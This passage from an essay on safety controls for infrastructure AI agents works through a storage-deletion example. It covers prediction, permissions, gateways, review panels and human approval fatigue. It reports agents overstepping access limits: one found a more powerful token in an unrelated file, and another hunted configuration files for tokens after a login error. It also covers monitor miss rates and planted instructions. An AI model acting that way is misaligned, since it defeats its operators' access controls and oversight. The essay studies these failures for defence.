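The sum covers the services that rely on the target. For each service s, w(s) is its share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the fraction of the simulated period that it spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

Suppose the ordering service has a weight of 1, the website 0.6, the phone app 0.3 and the warehouse screens 0.1. If the simulation deletes "orders-old" and runs for an hour without a restart, no service is degraded and the score is zero. If the ordering service restarts after 15 minutes, all four are degraded for three-quarters of the hour and the score is 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.5. Even with a perfect replica, the score depends on whether somebody thought to include a restart.

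*SafePred* (2026) is meant to catch this kind of delayed harm. It predicts the longer-term risks of an agent's next action on a computer and turns them into advice, because prediction alone may not stop the agent from repeating a risky action.

Predictions can also make agents less safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that choosing the action with the best predicted outcome tends to favour overly optimistic predictions. If an agent compares 20 volumes and deletes the one with the lowest predicted harm, that volume is more likely than the others to be one whose harm the model underestimated.

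*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents don't necessarily make good use of a simulator either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that predictions can be unreliable, and that even reliable ones may not change the agent's decision. It also found that building predictions more tightly into an agent's decisions doesn't always improve safety. A company should therefore test whether a predictor reduces harmful actions, as well as whether its predictions are accurate.

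### The record an agent should see

Each of these methods gives the agent only part of what it needs to know. Before deleting "orders-old", the agent should see the relevant facts together in a short record, such as the invented example below.

| Question | Entry | Source | Age | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it live? | The volume is in the production account, with no server attached | Cloud provider | 1 minute | High |
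| Who depends on it? | The ordering service reads it at each restart | Start-up script on the live server | Read 2 minutes ago | High |
| | 40,000 customers and 25 staff rely on that service | Dependency graph and customer accounts | 1 day | Medium |
| | **Unknown:** whether anything else reads it | Access logs show no other reader | Last 30 days | None |
| When would it fail? | A deployment tonight will restart the ordering service | Deployment tool | 1 minute | High |
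| What would failure cost? | About $200,000 for a three-hour outage | Finance team's estimate | 4 months | Low |
| | **Unknown:** whether any orders are urgent | No record found | Searched today | None |
| Can it be undone? | No backup exists; making one would cost $10 | Backup system | 1 minute | High |
| | **Unknown:** whether the service would start from a restored copy | No test on record | Searched today | None |
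| Is it in scope? | The task is to cut the storage bill and doesn't name this volume | Task description | Today | High |
| | **Unknown:** whether the ordering team agrees | Nobody has asked them | Not applicable | None |

The second row is enough to rule out deletion, so the agent doesn't need to resolve the unknowns first. They would matter much more without that row, for example if the agent had only the logs and had never opened the start-up script. If the ordering service restarts exactly every six weeks, there is about a 29% chance that 30 days of logs contain no restart. An entry reading "no dependencies" would hide this, but the agent would know what to check next if the entry read "No reader found in 30 days of logs, which may not include a restart".

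The age of a fact should be counted from when somebody last confirmed it. If an agent read a dependency list a minute ago but somebody last confirmed the list a month ago, the entry should give its age as a month.

Confidence should depend on the kind of evidence. For example, the company could give high confidence to a script on the live server, medium to a record that people maintain, and low to a guess based on a volume's name. Where possible, a program should apply these ratings and fill in the record, because an agent could enter its assumption that the volume is unused as a fact.

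The company should show the record immediately before the deletion, though an agent can still read it and go ahead.

### Stale and excessive information

The simplest remedy for stale data is for the agent to look up fast-changing information just before it acts. For written notes, Jarmak recommends giving each entry an owner and a stated reason for including it. Jarmak also stores a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with some notes. If the file changes, its new hash no longer matches the stored one, so somebody knows to review the note.

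A hash can show that the start-up script has changed since someone wrote the note about "orders-old". If another team writes a new program that reads the same volume, the script stays the same, so the hash won't show it. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the change made the note wrong, so a person or an agent has to check each one.

Too much information causes different problems. Important lines are harder to spot in a long record, and long instruction files are more likely to contradict themselves. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. Google's AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts, uses as little text as possible at each step so that the model doesn't lose track during a long incident.

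For "orders-old", the company could give the agent only facts about that volume and the services connected to it, with links to everything else. But whoever designs the filter has to predict what will matter. A filter that kept only connections active in the past week would usually remove the one between the ordering service and the volume.

### Planted information and customer data

An agent that reads tickets, logs and wiki pages can read false information that an attacker has planted there. *Harness Engineering* describes an agent that scans its instruction files for hidden instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds a suspicious pattern. Such a scan may catch text that tells the agent to delete a volume, but it would probably miss a false statement that the company retired "orders-old" in March, because that looks like any other note.

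A stronger remedy is to demand better evidence for claims that would permit a deletion than for claims that would prevent one. The agent should accept a report that a volume is unused only if it comes from a source that few people can edit and a second source confirms it. This fails if the sources aren't independent, for example if a catalogue copies its entries from the wiki. Tool labels can also be false, and under the protocol's rules hosts should not rely on labels from servers they have no reason to trust.

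Giving an agent access to customer data also creates a risk that an attacker could steal it. Model Context Protocol cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information outside the company. An attacker could use the untrusted content to get the agent to send out the private data. An agent has all three abilities if it opens customers' accounts to find out who would be harmed, reads tickets from the public and can send email.

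The agent rarely needs names or order histories to judge the harm. A separate program could give it totals instead, for example that 40,000 customers use the service and 12 of them buy medical supplies. That protects most people's privacy, but someone must already have identified the 12. Small groups can also be easy to recognise. For example, a record that lists one hospital in a town with only one reveals which hospital it is.

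## Limiting what agents can do when they do not know

If the agent in the storage case could not delete volumes, the company could keep taking orders even if the agent did not know what the ordering service reads at each restart. A company could therefore spend less effort on informing its agents and more on limiting what they can do. This argument has three premises.

1. Somebody can identify the dangerous actions in advance.
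2. The limits hold whatever the agent believes.
3. The useful work that the limits block is worth losing.

The argument for limiting permissions is attractive because models sometimes read a warning and go ahead anyway. An agent that lacks permission for an action can't take it, whether it ignored a warning or never saw one.

### Permissions and separate environments

When an agent sends a command, the receiving system checks which account sent it and what that account may do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that agents at Google must have identities separate from their developers' and get access only when a task needs it. If an agent had a developer's standing credentials, one bad prompt could bring down services worldwide. In the storage case, the agent's account could have permission to list and back up volumes but not to delete them.

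Separate environments extend this to whole groups of systems. If staging and production use different accounts, credentials for one don't work in the other, and an agent that confuses the two gets an error.

These limits work regardless of what the agent believes, but only if it has no other way to act. The PocketOS agent found a more powerful token in an unrelated file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case inside the company, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* proposes a final safeguard in the operating system that would intercept destructive commands and either block them or require outside confirmation. This would work even if the model and the program around it were both wrong.

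People also weaken limits without meaning to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without their approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

A stricter design lets the agent propose changes but not make them. In *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), the agent writes each proposal in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks it against the rules for that kind of task, records it and applies it. The program rejected no proposals in two trial projects. This is good evidence that agents can work within the format, but it gives little reason to think the checks would stop a harmful proposal.

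### Rate limits and automatic stops

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time, and an automatic stop halts it when something looks wrong. Google requires both for agents in production. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model reviews commands in place of the user, goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

A rate limit helps only if the harm shows up before the agent has finished. Suppose the company has 200 old volumes, allows five deletions a day and halts the agent at the first outage. If a wrong deletion causes an outage within a day, the company will lose only a few volumes before the halt. But if the affected services restart every six weeks, the agent could delete all 200 in 40 days, before any failure appears.

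### Delayed deletion, backups and undo

With delayed deletion, a system hides data immediately but erases it later, as Railway does after 48 hours. A restart would have only about a 5% chance of happening within 48 hours of the deletion of "orders-old", so the volume would probably be erased before anyone noticed it was needed. A delay of more than six weeks would be much safer and would cost only the extra storage. The company could also hide the volume and deliberately restart its services at a quiet hour to see what fails, though somebody would have to know which services to restart.

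Backups protect data from an agent only if the agent can't delete them too, so they usually need to be in an account the agent can't access.

Undoing a software change often means returning to the previous version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this gets riskier as agents write more code, because it may also remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They prefer to switch off the faulty feature or have an AI system write a targeted repair. Dos Santos Filho's design keeps a permanent log from which a program can rebuild the project's recorded state and check it for discrepancies. Such a log can help engineers find the change they need to reverse, but if a volume holding customers' orders is deleted, the log entry for the deletion doesn't contain those orders.

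### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a small share of servers or users, checks the results and then applies it more widely. Bilal and colleagues point out that the intermediate stages have to be safe as well as the final one. A network can lose traffic halfway through an update even if the finished configuration is correct.

Staging works best when a change can be divided and its harm appears quickly. The company can't delete "orders-old" for 1% of its customers. It could delete one old volume and wait before deleting the rest, but it would again have to wait longer than the interval between restarts.

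*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a report on agents that repair networks, gives encouraging results for limits like these. Every automatic rollback finished within its time limit, and no action an agent took alone went beyond its predicted blast radius. The second result depends partly on how large the predicted radii were, since an action is more likely to stay within a large one.

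### One request through Google's gateway

Google combines many of these limits in a gateway called Actus, which agents must go through to change production. Suppose servers in one location start returning errors, and AI Operator, the agent that responds to alerts, decides to redirect their traffic. Based on the account by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the request would go roughly as follows.

1. AI Operator chooses the traffic tool from a list that the gateway provides. It can't run a script of its own.
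2. It asks the gateway to evaluate the action, and the gateway fills in the details and produces a concrete plan.
3. The gateway does a dry run, confirms that the action addresses an open incident and checks for other changes in progress.
4. Fixed rules check that the remaining servers have enough capacity and that the action is within global rate limits.
5. If AI Operator has asked to act alone and the risk is acceptable, the gateway carries out the plan. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway sends the plan to an engineer for approval.
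6. The gateway monitors whether the action worked. If the alert continues after a set period, AI Operator investigates again and looks for another remedy.

The same capacity and rate checks apply to people and agents, so a confident but mistaken explanation has no effect on them. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act alone.

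Whether an agent may act alone depends on its autonomy level.

| Level | What the automated system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitors | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1 | Also investigates and suggests causes | Approve and carry out any action |
| L2 | Also carries out actions | Approve each plan first |
| L3 | Approves and carries out actions in well-defined situations | Handle new or multi-step problems |
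| L4 | Manages the whole incident, changing its plan as needed | Set the rules and supervise |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. To move to a higher level, an agent has to succeed consistently on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right response. The risk of an action can change from hour to hour, so the gateway can downgrade an L3 request to L2 even if the agent has a good record for that type of action.

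If the storage agent asked this gateway to delete "orders-old", the request would fail at step 3, because no incident is open. The check would protect the volume without using any information about restarts. It would also block every other deletion meant to save money, so the company would need different rules for routine maintenance.

### Dividing actions into low-risk and high-risk sets

Bilal and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted repairs into low-risk ones, which have well-tested ways to reverse them, and high-risk ones, which can have lasting side effects or break assumptions that other software relies on. High-risk repairs include changes to a database's structure and permanent changes to settings. The researchers want each organisation to put this division into enforced policy, because an agent might not follow it if it were only in the prompt.

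*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) gives an example with three sets of actions. The system may retry a failed task automatically, needs one approval for a medium-risk action, and always needs a person for a high-risk action, including anything that involves deleting data. Deleting "orders-old" would therefore need a person, whatever the agent believed about it.

Lists like this work less well when an action's danger depends on the situation. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) points out that restarting a service can corrupt work in progress, and that rolling back a healthy copy can reduce capacity just as demand rises. Many companies would list retries and restarts as low-risk, but once "orders-old" is gone, restarting the ordering service stops the shop from taking orders.

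In Claude Code's automatic mode, a reviewing model judges each command in context. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't argue for approval. In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

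In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The system is designed to block an agent from deleting shared code branches after a request to "clean up old branches", and it might block the deletion of the "orders-old" volume for the same reason. It wouldn't need information about the ordering service, because "cut the storage bill" doesn't name that volume.

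People can identify many dangerous kinds of action in advance, especially permanent deletions, but it is much harder to list every situation in which an ordinary action becomes dangerous.

### Having several models certify a change

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose having a panel of AI models review each infrastructure change. In one of their examples, which resembles the storage case, an agent needs disk space and finds a backup folder called "active". It misunderstands the name and uses a valid, permitted command to delete the database's only usable restore points.

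Under their proposal, the agent would first have to submit the change for review.

1. The agent states what it wants to change and what must still be true afterwards, and attaches its evidence.
2. The system scores how serious the change could be and selects two, four or seven reviewers.
3. The reviewers use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each gets a read-only snapshot of the relevant systems and votes.
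4. A separate gate makes the change only if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no key reviewer has vetoed it with high confidence.

The seriousness score starts from a base:

base = max(blast radius × privilege, γ × irreversibility, λ × data sensitivity)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and γ and λ are weights that the company chooses. The system then raises the score if the evidence is thin or old. Using the maximum makes the score less sensitive to missing records. If irreversibility is 0.9 and γ is 1, deleting "orders-old" scores at least 0.9 even if the records wrongly show that nobody depends on it.

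He and Yu tested the method on invented scenarios, with 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using the same model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Its median review time was 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk.

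The panel whose members all used the same model did no better than a single model, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. Seven reviewers that each missed 18.5% of unsafe changes would all miss only about one in 135,000 unsafe changes if their errors were independent, but would do no better than one reviewer if they shared every mistake. When He and Yu simulated different degrees of shared error, the mixed panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 8.4% with fully shared ones.

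The comparison probably overstates the benefit of mixing models. The single-model panel used a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use leading models, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers.

Reviewers who see the same evidence can also make the same mistake. If the snapshot leaves out the ordering service's start-up script, seven different models could all reasonably conclude that nothing uses "orders-old". The study's main results exclude 40 ambiguous scenarios in which important information was missing. Those scenarios are the most like the storage case, so the 0.3% figure is weak evidence of how the panel would handle it.

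### How closely people review agents' requests

Human approval also depends on what the approver knows. A manager who sees only "Delete orders-old? No server attached" knows no more than the agent does and could approve the same mistake.

Many people don't look closely at such requests anyway. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

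Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

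Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, though most of the requests are probably harmless. It also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

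The testers were using a test environment instead of their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than they would at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default setting. Even so, the set-up alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Adding human review to the automatic check would have made little difference in this experiment. Automatic mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. This advice may be consistent with that result, because an engineer who examines one important change a day may be much more careful than someone answering their fiftieth request.

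What people see also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several kinds of action without close review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, and were less sure how agents made decisions or used data. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may be tired.

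A company could ask for fewer approvals by having people write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this in a simulated day of agent actions. In the first group of participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Writing a good rule requires foreseeing the situations it will cover, which may be harder than judging a request on the screen.

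*Safe Remediation* proposes varying how often a system asks for approval based on the engineers' workload, the importance of the service and the level of confidence in the diagnosis. This would reduce fatigue, but engineers are often busiest during an incident, when a wrong action can do the most damage.

### The useful work that limits block

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents how they reduced risk. The developers' methods included approval steps and reversible actions, but limiting an agent's autonomy also narrowed what it could do or made it less flexible.

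Suppose the company has 100 volumes like "orders-old", each with a 2% chance of being in use. On the earlier figures, deleting them all at once has an expected loss of about $370,000, so a complete ban on deletion is far better than an unrestricted agent. But the ban also gives up the expected gain of $24,400 from running a conclusive $50 check on each volume and deleting the unused ones. A ban makes most sense when nobody can reliably check whether a volume is in use.

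More selective limits disrupt an agent's work less. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, automatic mode would wrongly block about one command in a 300-command job, and the agent would usually try another way.

Waiting for human approval costs more during an outage. He and Yu assume, without measuring it, that an approval typically takes 12 minutes. A shop losing $20,000 an hour would therefore lose $4,000 during each approval.

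### Agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues for agents as first responders, and a central reason is the problems caused by waiting for people. Many companies have an engineer on call at all hours. Tane argues that they designed this system, including which alerts to send, around limited human attention. An agent can investigate every alert, so companies could monitor far more signals and wake an engineer only for problems the agent can't solve. The agent would need access to everything a senior engineer would consult, including logs, recent changes, service ownership and how these connect. Tane is building a product to do this.

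Anthropic already does something similar for failures in building and testing software. Its *Claude on call* describes an evening when about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature that morning. A wrong diagnosis in this kind of work would usually do less harm than a wrong change to a live system.

Lorin Hochstein replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will fix many problems, but says they will need permission to act on their own to do so. He expects agents will eventually face an incident they can't handle, try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers would join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He thinks more capable agents will be harder to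 predict, because they may pursue goals in ways no colleague would.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is beyond it. Tane's plan depends on agents doing so, but the evidence so far favours Hochstein, since agents in the SecondChance tests rarely recovered fully from an earlier agent's error. Hochstein's view is still a forecast, and it doesn't show that agents would cause more harm overall than tired engineers.

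Limits could reduce the risk he describes. Google's Red Button would stop agents from making further changes while engineers took over. A company could also require an agent to hand over to engineers after one failed repair, whereas AI Operator looks for another remedy when a repair fails. Tane's suggested first step avoids most of the danger because, for two weeks, the agent only reads data and posts its diagnoses, which engineers compare with their own.

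### Who has to know about "orders-old"

Each limit that might protect "orders-old" requires somebody other than the agent to know something.

| Limit | What the person responsible needs to know |
|---|---|
| The agent may delete only unused volumes | That a service may use a volume only when it restarts |
| The system erases volumes 48 hours after deletion | How long a service can run without reading the volume |
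| The agent may delete five volumes a day | How soon a wrong deletion would cause a visible failure |
| The agent may restart services without approval | Whether each service still has everything it needs to start |
| A manager approves each deletion | That the ordering service needs this volume |

Moving the need for knowledge in this way can still be an improvement, because the person who sets a limit can take a week over it and consult colleagues, and often needs only general knowledge. For example, a rule to keep every deleted production volume for 90 days would let the company recover "orders-old" after the next restart, even if everyone there had forgotten what it was for. Whoever wrote the rule would need to know only that some services go weeks without restarting.

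However, a mistake in a limit, such as the overly broad permissions of PocketOS's token, affects every agent that relies on it. Limits can also go out of date. If the ordering team switches to restarting its service only twice a year, 90 days will no longer be long enough, and the person who chose that number may never hear about the change.
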